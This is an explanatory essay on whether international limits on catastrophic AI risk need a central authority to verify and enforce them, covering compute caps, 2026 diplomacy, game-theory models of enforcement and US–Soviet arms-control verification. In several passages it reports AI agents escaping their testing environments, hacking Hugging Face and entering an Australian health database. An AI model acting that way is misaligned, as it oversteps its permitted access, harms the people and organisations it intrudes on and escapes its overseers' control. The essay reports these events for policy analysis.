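# Do limits on catastrophic AI risk need a central authority to verify and enforce them?

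## What would have to be verified and enforced, and what is a central authority?

International limits on catastrophic AI risk are proposed agreements by which states would restrict the building or use of the most dangerous AI systems. As of December 2026, no treaty sets a ceiling on how powerful a system a company or state may build. Much of the argument over whether such a treaty could work concerns who would detect cheating and what anyone could do about it. Some advocates want a single international body with its own inspectors. Others expect states to manage with their intelligence services, national regulators, trade controls on the necessary equipment, and various treaties and meetings.

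The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal for international prohibitions, lists engineered pandemics among the dangers of AI and warns that people may soon find it hard to keep meaningful control over AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, gave the UN Security Council a similar list in September 2026. He named catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power, according to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. A limit on development would mostly address misuse and loss of control. It could make concentration of power worse if a few licensed developers kept the right to do what everyone else had given up.

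### Three kinds of limit

The limit that researchers discuss most is a compute cap, a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI model. Training gives a model its abilities by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on vast amounts of data. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The work runs on AI chips, specialised processors that perform enormous numbers of these steps in parallel. The chips are housed in data centres, buildings with the power supply, cooling and fast internal connections that let many thousands of chips work on one model. A chip of the generation that Nvidia began selling in 2022 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision usual in training, and newer ones perform several times as many. A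 hundred thousand of the 2022 chips would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or about five weeks at a more realistic third of full speed. Including cooling and networking, they would use roughly as much electricity as a hundred thousand American homes.

Those physical facts explain the appeal of limiting compute. Software and data cost almost nothing to copy, whereas someone has to manufacture, ship, house and power chips. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators already presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then takes on extra duties. A cap would go further and forbid training above a set amount of compute. But compute is only a proxy for danger. Better training methods get the same ability out of fewer operations, so a fixed cap grows looser every year unless somebody has the authority to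 lower it.

States could instead ban a type of training run regardless of its size, such as one in which AI systems design and train their own successor without human approval. Verifiers would then need to know what a party's chips were computing, not just how many it had. Developers have commercial and sometimes military reasons to conceal what their chips are computing.

Compulsory testing before release is the mildest of the three, and the one with the most support from governments. Someone has to confirm that the tests were done honestly and that the model on sale is the one that evaluators saw. A rule that applied only at release would also not cover damage that a model does while it is still in the laboratory. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts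 open-source models. The UN's scientific panel described the episode in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

### Four functions

Diplomats use "verification" to mean finding out whether a party is keeping its commitments, and "enforcement" to mean penalizing violations or making them impossible. Each term covers several jobs that different people could do. It helps to separate detecting a violation, judging it, punishing it, and responding to an incident, because a central body may be indispensable for one and useless for another.

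Detection means gathering the facts. States can declare their data centres and chips, but a cheat would leave some out, and these are the hardest to find. States can look for them with national technical means, which are a state's own instruments for watching another from outside, such as satellites and signals interception. Two states can also agree to reciprocal inspection, in which each sends its own officials to the other's sites with no international body involved. Or they can admit an inspectorate, an international organisation whose own staff inspect sites inside member states. Detection has to happen within the breakout time, which is the time a violator needs to go from starting a violation to gaining what the limit was meant to prevent. In the example above, a party with a hundred thousand undeclared chips could finish a run that breaks the 10^26 FLOP cap in about five weeks, while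 one with ten thousand would need most of a year. Inspections frequent enough to catch the second party in time could be too infrequent to catch the first.

Judging means deciding whether the facts amount to a violation, which can be unclear even when the facts are known. Suppose a developer trains a model to just under the cap and hands it to a partner firm, which trains it further. Whether that counts as one training run or two depends on how someone interprets the agreement, and the accused state will have its own interpretation. Either a person, committee or court decides, or each government decides for itself.

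Punishment may be economic sanctions, a cutoff of supplies or, at the extreme, force. A cutoff is a real possibility here because the chip industry has chokepoints, which are steps in the supply chain that so few firms can perform that whoever controls them can cut others off. The most advanced chip factories, for example, depend on lithography machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. A government with leverage over a chokepoint can penalise a violator without asking any international body, but it can just as easily penalise a rival that has violated nothing.

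Incident response differs from the other functions because an AI system can escape control even in a company that has followed every rule. The Center on International Cooperation notes that on the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a state-run Australian database of health statistics. Because the developer was American, the Australian government had no authority over the company that had the information. Responders need to act quickly and know whom to call, and a slow, careful procedure for assigning blame could get in their way.

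### How central is central?

In this debate, a central authority is a single international body with its own power to inspect, judge compliance, or punish, though not necessarily all three. The existing bodies that people hold up as models differ widely in how much of this power they have.

| What the body does | What it leaves to states | An example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Collects declarations and circulates them | Checking, judging and punishing | The small support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention |
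| Writes common standards and convenes members | Applying the standards, and everything after | The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision |
| Sends its own inspectors and reports what they find | Judging and punishing | The UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who reported to the Security Council |
| Inspects and also rules on compliance | Punishing | The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose Board of Governors can find a state in breach |
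| Orders penalties that bind all members | Carrying the penalties out | The UN Security Council, unless a permanent member uses its veto |

The alternative to a central authority is a set of loosely coupled forums, meaning separate treaties, networks and meetings that share members and information but have no authority above them all. These include transgovernmental networks, in which regulators from different countries cooperate directly, usually without a treaty. The closest thing AI has to such a network is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which governments compare methods for testing models.

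Scholars who appear to disagree about centralisation are often discussing different rows of the table. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues for updating existing UN institutions instead of creating a global AI agency, because AI raises distinct problems in each field and no single agency is likely to handle them all. This is a good argument against a body with a mandate over everything from copyright to weapons, but a weaker one against an inspectorate that only counts chips. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global*, thinks a "central coordinating mechanism" could reduce the cross-border harms that a patchwork of standards creates or worsens. But coordination is near the top of the table, and a government could accept it while refusing every inspector.

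### The positions of governments in 2026

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 governments and the European Union committed to developing common thresholds of unacceptable risk and compatible safety tests, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. The American position had hardened by September 2025, when a US official told the Security Council that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces this stance to the administration's AI Action Plan, which criticized burdensome rules and growing Chinese influence in international bodies. The administration preferred to set standards by getting other countries to adopt American technology.

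On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, the leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). "Frontier" models are the most capable of their time. The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators, and asked governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene governments once AI models passed certain capability thresholds. The call was open for others to join, and the count had risen to 21 countries when the Dutch government published it the next day.

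The wording is cautious. Members would "explore" an institution that would "enable" verification, which could mean sending inspectors or publishing a manual for national inspectors. Journalists described a stronger role. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, says the body would verify compliance. The signatories did not give it power to judge or punish, and they did not ask for a compute cap. Their trigger was a model's capability, which evaluators can establish only by testing the model.

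The missing signatures matter more than the cautious wording. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent, although Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates had signed. The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, had therefore not agreed even to explore such a body, and no limit on frontier development could hold without them. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI. At the same session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight.

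On 23 September, France, as president of the Security Council, convened ministers for the Council's first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Three company heads spoke, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. According to Xinhua, Amodei wanted narrow bans that every country could support, such as one on using AI to develop biological weapons, and evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and check each other's commitments. He also proposed common standards for testing models and a system for notifying governments of incidents that matter to global security. Altman likewise asked for common standards and for fast, accurate incident reporting. None of these proposals strictly requires a single body. National institutes could run common tests, and governments could notify one another directly, as the United States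 and China were then discussing in a separate channel for AI incidents.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). But he urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to share best practice (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*). Russia's delegate took a similar position on national control, saying that each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua's Chinese service).

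France and Britain both wanted more than this. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared AI to the atom and asked states to write rules within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, told the Council that Britain would make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. The G20 is an example of a loosely coupled forum. Its members include the United States, China and India, but it has no inspectors or permanent secretariat, so someone else would have to check compliance with any standard agreed there.

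In September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that he supported the UN as the main channel and wanted a broadly accepted global framework soon, along with better emergency response and cross-border cooperation. In Xinhua's report of the speech, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he also attacked exclusive "small circles" in technology and invited states to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body that China promoted. The report includes nothing from him on inspection. A government can favour a global framework and still be unwilling to open its data centres, and Fu's speech doesn't show whether China would open its own.

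Diplomacy since then has moved toward the lighter end of the scale. On 9 November nine states, including Britain, France and Japan, signed a declaration in Paris with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China signed. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits developers to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with credible third-party evaluation, and to be able to shut models down even during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment therefore covers models still in the laboratory, which a release test misses. The signatories created no new institution, but they agreed to strengthen existing incident-reporting arrangements and to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

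Fu returned to the Council on 24 November and repeated his support for the UN as the main channel. He also warned against overstretching the concept of national security and "erecting technological barriers", in the words of Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The obvious target is the US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, in place since 2022, which are also the most readily available tool for enforcing a compute cap without a central authority. Washington uses its control over the supply chain while rejecting a global institution, which Beijing endorses.

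## What kind of game is a limit on dangerous AI, and what enforcement does it need?

How much enforcement a limit needs depends largely on how much a state could gain by breaking it. We can compare agreements in this respect using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of each player's possible moves and a number, called a payoff, for how much each player values each outcome. Four simple games cover most agreements states might try to make about dangerous AI. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Where a cell holds two numbers, the first is the payoff to the state named in the row.

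### Four games

In a coordination game, the players want to match each other, though they may disagree about how. Suppose the United States and China both want compatible safety tests for AI models, but the Americans prefer method A and the Chinese prefer method B.

| | China uses A | China uses B |
|---|---|---|
| United States uses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| United States uses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both use A, neither gains by switching alone, so nobody has to police the agreement. The two sides only need a focal point, an option that each expects the other to choose because it stands out, such as a method that most laboratories already use. China might keep arguing that B would be better, but it has no reason to use B in secret, because a test that doesn't match the other side's is useless to it.

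The assurance game is better known as the stag hunt. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, describes hunters who have surrounded a stag. If they all stay in place, they all eat well, but if one runs after a passing rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. (Political scientists use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states.) Two states are in this position if each would rather nobody built a dangerous AI system than be the only one to build it.

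| | Other state holds back | Other state builds |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Builds | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A state that expects its partner to hold back will hold back too, since 4 beats 3, and a state that expects its partner to build will build, since 2 beats 0. With these numbers, it should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will. Reassurance keeps the deal together, and it can come from declarations, visits and open records. Threats add little, because a state is already worse off if it cheats a partner who is keeping the bargain.

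In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating a faithful partner is the best outcome of all.

| | Other state holds back | Other state builds |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each state does better by building, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other builds. So both build and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. Reassurance doesn't help, because a state gains by building even when it is certain its rival won't. The deal can survive only if each side can detect cheating and punish it enough to outweigh the gain.

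The weakest-link game has more players, and a single violator undoes everyone else's restraint. The table gives the payoffs for one state among eleven.

| | All ten others hold back | At least one other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Builds | 3 | 2 |

The numbers are the same as in the stag hunt, but the state now has to trust ten partners. If their decisions are independent, it must be about 96 percent sure of each one to be two-thirds sure of them all. One government with different preferences, or one that can't control a company on its territory, is enough to spoil the result, and punishing it afterwards doesn't restore what the others have lost. Such a deal needs universal coverage, meaning that every state able to do the forbidden thing has either joined or lost the ability. Oye notes that cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows, and that governments sometimes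 respond by splitting a large negotiation into bilateral or regional deals that yield smaller gains. Splitting the deal doesn't work in a pure weakest-link game, because partial restraint has no value.

### Punishment and the time it takes to notice

Cooperation is easier to sustain in a prisoner's dilemma when the same states play it repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until it sees the other building, and from then on builds forever. Let T be the payoff for building while the other holds back (5 in the table), R the payoff when both hold back (3), and P the payoff when both build (1). Let d, the discount factor, measure from 0 to 1 how much a payoff in the next period is worth today. A patient government has a d close to 1, and d is lower for a government that faces an election or expects new technology to make the agreement irrelevant.

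A state that always holds back receives R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. One that cheats receives T once and P ever after, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good when

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which is 2/4, or 0.5, with these payoffs. This assumes that the other side notices after one period. If the cheat goes unnoticed for k periods, it collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes

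d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With a delay of four periods, d has to be at least 0.84, and with a delay of twelve, at least about 0.94. This means a state has to care at least half as much about the period when its punishment begins as about the present one. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) derives an equivalent condition for a continuous-time model.

Governments can make the condition easier to meet by detecting cheating sooner or punishing it more harshly. If the victims also cut off the cheater's supplies, leaving it with −3 per period instead of 1, the right-hand side falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and with a four-period delay d has to be only at least 0.71. Control over the chip trade could make this punishment possible.

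Detection does not have to be certain either. Suppose the other side has a chance q of noticing a violation in each period. With the original payoffs, a state does at least as well by holding back when q ≥ (1 − d)/d. If d is 0.9, one chance in nine is enough. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that the chance could be much higher, because inspectors who worked alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, questioned them and examined the hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. If that is right, the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is manageable. The formula is the same whether those inspectors work for a rival government or an international organisation.

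### A gain that nobody can take back

All of these calculations assume that the victim of a betrayal will still be able to punish it. Fearon points out that this assumption can fail in civil wars, where one faction may use a single betrayal of a power-sharing deal to eliminate its opponents or weaken them for good. In that case, the threat of retaliation can't enforce the deal.

An AI agreement would have the same problem if breaking it led to a decisive and permanent advantage. Suppose a violator receives 5 in every period while it builds and W in every period after it finishes, where W is greater than 3. It always receives more than the 3 it would get by holding back. So no value of d makes holding back the better choice, and patience makes matters worse, because a patient state gives more weight to a permanent gain. Threats of later punishment won't deter a state that expects to be beyond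 punishment. Other states have to stop the attempt before it succeeds or deny the violator the means to begin. So breakout time, compared with the time others need to decide, can matter more than the size of any penalty.

Prevention doesn't have to be perfect to deter. Suppose W is 10 and a failed attempt leaves the violator with 1 per period. A very patient state will not try if its chance of success is below about 22 percent. But its rival may not know that the prize is worth 10 rather than 100. A government that faces permanent subjection if it guesses wrong will want the violator's chance of success to be much lower than 22 percent before it gives up its own programme. Deterring a cheat can therefore take much less verification than persuading its rival to sign.

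### Hard regimes, soft regimes and who does the watching

In the 1980s several political scientists used the difference between these games to explain why international institutions vary so much. As Fearon recounts, Arthur Stein and Duncan Snidal both argued that states face two kinds of cooperation problem, one like the coordination game and the other like the prisoner's dilemma. Stein's examples of the prisoner's dilemma included the American–Soviet talks on limiting strategic arms and the International Coffee Agreement, which divided up the world market. His examples of coordination included radio and air traffic conventions. Snidal's *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) criticised treating the prisoner's dilemma as the model for all cooperation, since coordination problems behave very differently. Charles Lipson had argued in 1984 that security agreements are harder to sustain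 than economic ones, because a state that keeps its word while a rival cheats can suffer grave losses at once. A country cheated on tariffs loses some income and can raise its own tariffs the next year.

This work contrasts "hard" security regimes, which define cheating precisely and have procedures to detect it, with softer forums, whose members agree on standards and then mostly follow them out of convenience. Limits on the most dangerous AI development need a hard regime because they concern security and states would be tempted to break them. A hard regime requires somebody to monitor compliance and punish violations, but the parties could do both themselves, so it doesn't necessarily require an international authority.

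*Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) offers a theory of when they will. In this theory, it depends on whether the victims of a violation can easily see that it has happened and who is responsible, and on whether their governments want to protect them. The combinations of these two factors produce four arrangements.

| | Victims can easily detect a violation | Victims cannot easily detect it |
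|---|---|---|
| Their governments want to protect them | Victims notice and their governments complain, as in world trade | States watch one another, or pay a treaty organisation to do it, as with nuclear non-proliferation |
| Their governments do not | Victims and campaign groups report it, as with human rights | Campaign groups do most of the work, as under many environmental treaties |

When a foreign government shuts an exporter out of its market, the exporter knows at once and can complain to its own government. The world trade system therefore operates without inspectors. Its secretariat reviews members' trade policies, but Dai finds that these reviews play little part in uncovering violations. A secret nuclear weapons programme, by contrast, has no visible effect on other countries until somebody tests a bomb. South Africa kept about twenty years of nuclear work largely hidden from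 the public. States that feared such programmes had good reason to give the International Atomic Energy Agency the money and authority for routine inspections.

A forbidden training run would be more like the weapons programme than the tariff. The potential victims are other states, which want to protect themselves but would feel nothing until the system was in use. Dai's table lists two arrangements for such cases, and Dai expects the treaty organisation to win out when there are many members, because it is cheaper. Two states that inspect each other need two sets of visits. Twenty states that all inspect one another need 380, while a single inspectorate could do the job with 20. The case for a central monitor is therefore much stronger for an agreement among twenty countries than for one between Washington and Beijing. Even twenty countries might manage without one, since a few states with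 a great deal at stake may be willing to pay for most of the monitoring.

Other AI limits belong elsewhere in the table. If a company sells a model without the required safety tests, its competitors can buy access, test the model themselves and complain to their governments, much as exporters do. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's testing environments in July 2026 hacked another company, which had a strong reason to investigate. In such a case the victim can see the effect but may struggle to identify the source, and Dai counts victims as cheap monitors only if they can do both. Requiring developers to preserve records and open them to foreign victims might then help more than a corps of inspectors.

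Dai's theory explains which arrangements states are likely to set up and keep paying for. Dai notes that it doesn't show these arrangements catch the most cheating, and in AI, the arrangements states will sustain could fall far short of what is needed. Dai also distinguishes people who can collect information from those who can use it to change a government's behaviour. An inspectorate might be the best way to find hidden chips and still have no part in the response.

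### Whether good compliance needs punishment

Some scholars doubt that punishment does much to make states keep their treaties. The best known are Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two lawyers who wrote on treaties in the early 1990s and belonged to what critics called the managerial school. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, summarise the school's position before attacking it. The managerialists hold that states mostly keep their agreements, and that enforcement has little to do with why. When a state fails to comply, it is usually because the treaty is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or skill to carry it out, or circumstances have changed beyond its control. They argue that sanctions are costly and that in practice only great powers can impose them. They prefer consultation, technical and financial help,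 ways to resolve disputes, and above all transparency, since a state that expects to be discovered has less to gain from cheating even if nobody punishes it.

If they are right, an AI agreement needs expert staff, good information and patience. A body with these could do useful work without any power to judge or punish, and perhaps a network of national regulators could too.

Downs and colleagues accept that governments mostly comply with treaties, but not the lesson drawn from this. They imagine a school board member who compares concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by three-quarters. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier pieces. Governments similarly tend to sign treaties that they expect to keep, so a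 high rate of compliance may only mean that the treaties required little.

The paper calls the missing variable depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In its model of two countries negotiating over tariffs, each country charges a tariff of 100 percent if there is no treaty. If a treaty cuts tariffs by 5 percent, the threat of abandoning it for two periods is enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts raise the temptation to cheat faster than they raise the benefits of the treaty, so the punishment has to grow. Even if a single violation would end the treaty forever, the deepest cut the countries can sustain is about 37 percent.

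The historical evidence mostly fits. SALT II, the American–Soviet arms agreement of 1979, let each side increase its number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, according to Downs and colleagues. As trade agreements became more demanding over the decades, governments strengthened their enforcement. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited warships, was ambitious but had little enforcement, and several parties broke it. Japan's warship *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, which is hard to explain by vague wording in the treaty.

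The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and the reductions in strategic weapons that followed, fit the argument less well, since they were deep but had no formal means of punishing violations. The paper responds that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the weapons might have gone anyway. That is plausible, but an argument is hard to test if its counterexamples can be explained away like this. The paper's measure of depth is also crude, as it acknowledges, because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty.

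The warning about repertoire still seems right for AI. If governments required only the safety tests that leading developers already run, they would probably see excellent compliance but learn very little about whether a compute cap would hold. A cap set below the size of current training runs would be a deep commitment, and a violator would gain a lot immediately. But an agreement can need punishment without needing a central authority to impose it. Downs and colleagues themselves suspect that the most effective enforcement is often decentralised, with individual states acting through trade measures, domestic law or links to other issues. Both schools could therefore support loosely coupled forums, the managerialists because they think little punishment is necessary and their critics because individual states can punish violators.

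### Agreeing on the limit in the first place

Fearon thinks nearly every agreement involves both a coordination problem and a prisoner's dilemma, rather than just one or the other. States first have to choose among many possible deals, some better for one side and some for the other, and then they are tempted to cheat on the deal they chose. He models the first stage as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for its preferred terms while both are worse off without an agreement.

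The result runs against the usual advice to make cooperation last. States that care a great deal about the future can sustain an agreement more easily, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because the winner will enjoy them for longer. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, and governments discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest equilibrium of the game, they reach agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time. By the same formula, governments that discounted the future by only 2 percent a year would reach agreement within a year about 18 percent of the time, and would take five years on average. Fearon interprets part of the early Cold War this way. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production indefinitely,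 which gave Washington a reason to wait for better terms.

A compute cap would invite the same behaviour. A ceiling slightly above the largest American run to date would preserve an American lead, while a lower one would let China catch up. The terms also affect later enforcement. In the repeated game above, if a lopsided cap gave one state only 2 per period for holding back instead of 3, that state would need a d of 0.75 instead of 0.5 to resist cheating. A fair cap is easier to enforce, and making up for an unfair one with an inspectorate would be expensive.

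An international body might help the parties revise the cap. They would have to lower it repeatedly as training methods improve, and each revision would reopen the bargaining. If they gave a technical committee the power to adjust the cap, they would bargain once over the committee's rules instead of every year over the number. But they would bargain harder over the rules, since so much would depend on them.

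Fearon also predicts that when governments think nobody can monitor a deal, they may discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague commitments, or not negotiate at all. Much of the diplomacy of 2026 looks like this, including the appeal by 20 countries to "explore" an institution that could enable verification. The lack of serious bargaining over a cap may therefore reflect doubts about verification, which better technical means could reduce. A less hopeful explanation is deadlock, in which at least one side prefers an open race to mutual restraint, so there is no deal to enforce. Oye passes on a warning to those who study failed cooperation: "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock". If the American government really does prefer an open race, the design of an inspectorate doesn't matter.

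### Which game the main AI risks resemble

Misuse by third parties is closest to the weakest-link game. Governments have little to gain from a terrorist group that uses AI to design a pathogen, and a good deal to lose wherever they are. But if one country lets a developer publish the weights of a model that can help with such work, anybody can copy them, and other countries' safeguards protect much less. Some countries may fail to prevent this because they lack the expertise, and for them the managerial school's remedies of advice and money are the right ones. For now, universal coverage requires only the few countries whose firms can train such models, though that number will grow as training gets cheaper.

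The race for AI advantage looks like a prisoner's dilemma, and the winner's gain may be irreversible. According to an essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, some American and Chinese participants believe that the winner will "rule the world". The essay considers the race misguided but accepts that the winner might gain unassailable military dominance and that the loser could face annihilation in a war. The enforcement needed depends on whether the advantage would be decisive. A country with nuclear weapons can still inflict terrible punishment on a rival with better AI, unless that AI enables the rival to disarm it. Ordinary monitoring and retaliation could be enough if the advantage lasts for months and then spreads, but not if it is permanent, and neither side can find out beforehand which it will be.

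Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be, though being careful slows it down. The first team to finish wins, but the less careful it has been, the more likely its system is to cause a disaster for everyone. Danger rises with the number of teams and with their hostility to one another. It can also rise when the teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a stronger reason to take risks than one that doesn't know where it stands. Verifiers would therefore avoid this problem better by confirming only that each party was under the cap than by publishing how far each had got.

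The race is also less symmetrical than the tables suggest. *America First*, a newsletter essay, argues that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could slow down by itself. It points out that the case for a treaty assumes China might otherwise overtake. A country with a long lead could pause without anyone's permission or inspection, but the pause would use up the lead, and the country would then need the treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that the American lead in AI tests and safeguards, at least, is far from guaranteed, because Chinese researchers have been very inventive with much less computing power.

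Loss of control changes the payoffs, since a state that builds an uncontrollable system is among its victims. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma above also includes a chance that building leads to a catastrophe, which leaves each state with −15 instead of its usual payoff. This chance is assumed to be the same whether one state builds or both do, because only the first finished system matters. The table gives one state's expected payoffs for two levels of risk.

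| | Other state holds back | Other state builds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk 5%: holds back | 3 | −0.75 |
| Risk 5%: builds | 4 | 0.2 |
| Risk 20%: holds back | 3 | −3 |
| Risk 20%: builds | 1 | −2.2 |

At a 5 percent risk, this is still a prisoner's dilemma, because building is better whatever the other state does. At 20 percent it is a stag hunt. Building alone is worth 1, compared with 3 for mutual restraint, and a state should hold back if it sees more than about a 29 percent chance that the other will. The game changes at a risk of 10 percent, because of a higher estimate of the danger and without any new inspections or sanctions. If each project carried a separate 20 percent risk, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival went ahead.

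Several recent arguments about American and Chinese policy depend on this kind of shift. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a scenario where the US government "wakes up" to the risk that AI could destroy humanity, and a treaty with China suddenly becomes politically possible. Ahead of a meeting between the two countries' leaders due in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, cited models that had escaped containment as a reason for both countries to gain time for research on control. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the meeting's agenda. That is evidence of concern, but not of a shared estimate above any particular threshold.

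If both governments became alarmed, some cooperation would need hardly any enforcement. Each would want the other's systems to stay under control, and the Carnegie Endowment argues that both would benefit from sharing tests and safeguards. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cautions that cooperation between rivals also carries risks. For instance, a method for measuring a model's capabilities may also help a rival improve them.

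Punishing violators becomes more awkward as governments grow more alarmed about AI. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state punishes cheating by building dangerous AI too. If building it endangers everyone, that is a bad way to punish, and an alarmed government would prefer penalties that don't involve AI, such as cutting off the violator's supplies.

The hardest case may be one in which the governments disagree about the danger. If one puts the risk at 20 percent and the other at 5, the first is in a stag hunt and the second in a prisoner's dilemma. The first would want to keep a deal, but the second would break it if it thought it could get away with it. Beliefs are also hard to verify, because an unworried government has good reason to sound worried while it urges its rival to stop, and a sincerely worried one may lose office. If both governments feared the risk, an agreement could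 need less punishment for violations, but each would still want to inspect the other's data centres.

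## How did the United States and the Soviet Union verify arms limits without an inspectorate?

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, kept agreed limits on their nuclear weapons for most of the years between 1972 and 2026. They checked each other, and no international body inspected the weapons. They started by limiting what each could count from outside the other's territory, and let each other's officials in only when they wanted to limit something that satellites could miss.

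A failed negotiation had taught the United States and the Soviet Union to start with limits they could verify without inspections. In early 1963 they were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, but they disagreed over how many inspections a year to allow for telling underground explosions from earthquakes. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept up to three, and Washington wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). That summer they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions from a distance, and both went on testing underground.

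### Counting from orbit

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). One, the ABM Treaty, restricted anti-ballistic missile systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. Each side could defend two areas with up to 100 interceptors in each, and in 1974 they cut this to one area. Both had an interest in staying vulnerable, because a country that thought it could block a weakened counterattack might be tempted to strike first.

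The Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years. When the State Department (1972) sent the texts to Nixon, it put the land-based total at 1,054 for the United States and, by an American estimate, about 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The freeze could work without an official number because, on land, it only barred the two countries from starting to build new launchers.

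Both texts made the same promises on verification. Each side would check compliance with its own national technical means, such as satellites, and would not interfere with the other's or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. Blinding the other side's satellite therefore became a breach of the treaty. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, regard this open acceptance of each other's surveillance as a precedent.

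The negotiators chose limits that could be checked by satellite. A missile silo is a deep concrete shaft that takes months to dig and cannot move. Missile submarines come out of a few known shipyards, and analysts can count the launch hatches on their decks. Missiles can be stored out of sight in a warehouse, so the agreement counted launchers instead. It also tied some obligations to events that satellites could see. The Soviet Union could add submarine launchers beyond 740 only by scrapping older launchers, and it had to begin scrapping them no later than the day the submarine carrying the 741st began sea trials.

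Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, compare SALT I with similar but unsuccessful talks on a freeze in 1964. They attribute the difference to satellites, which had improved enough by the end of the 1960s for each side to monitor the other on its own.

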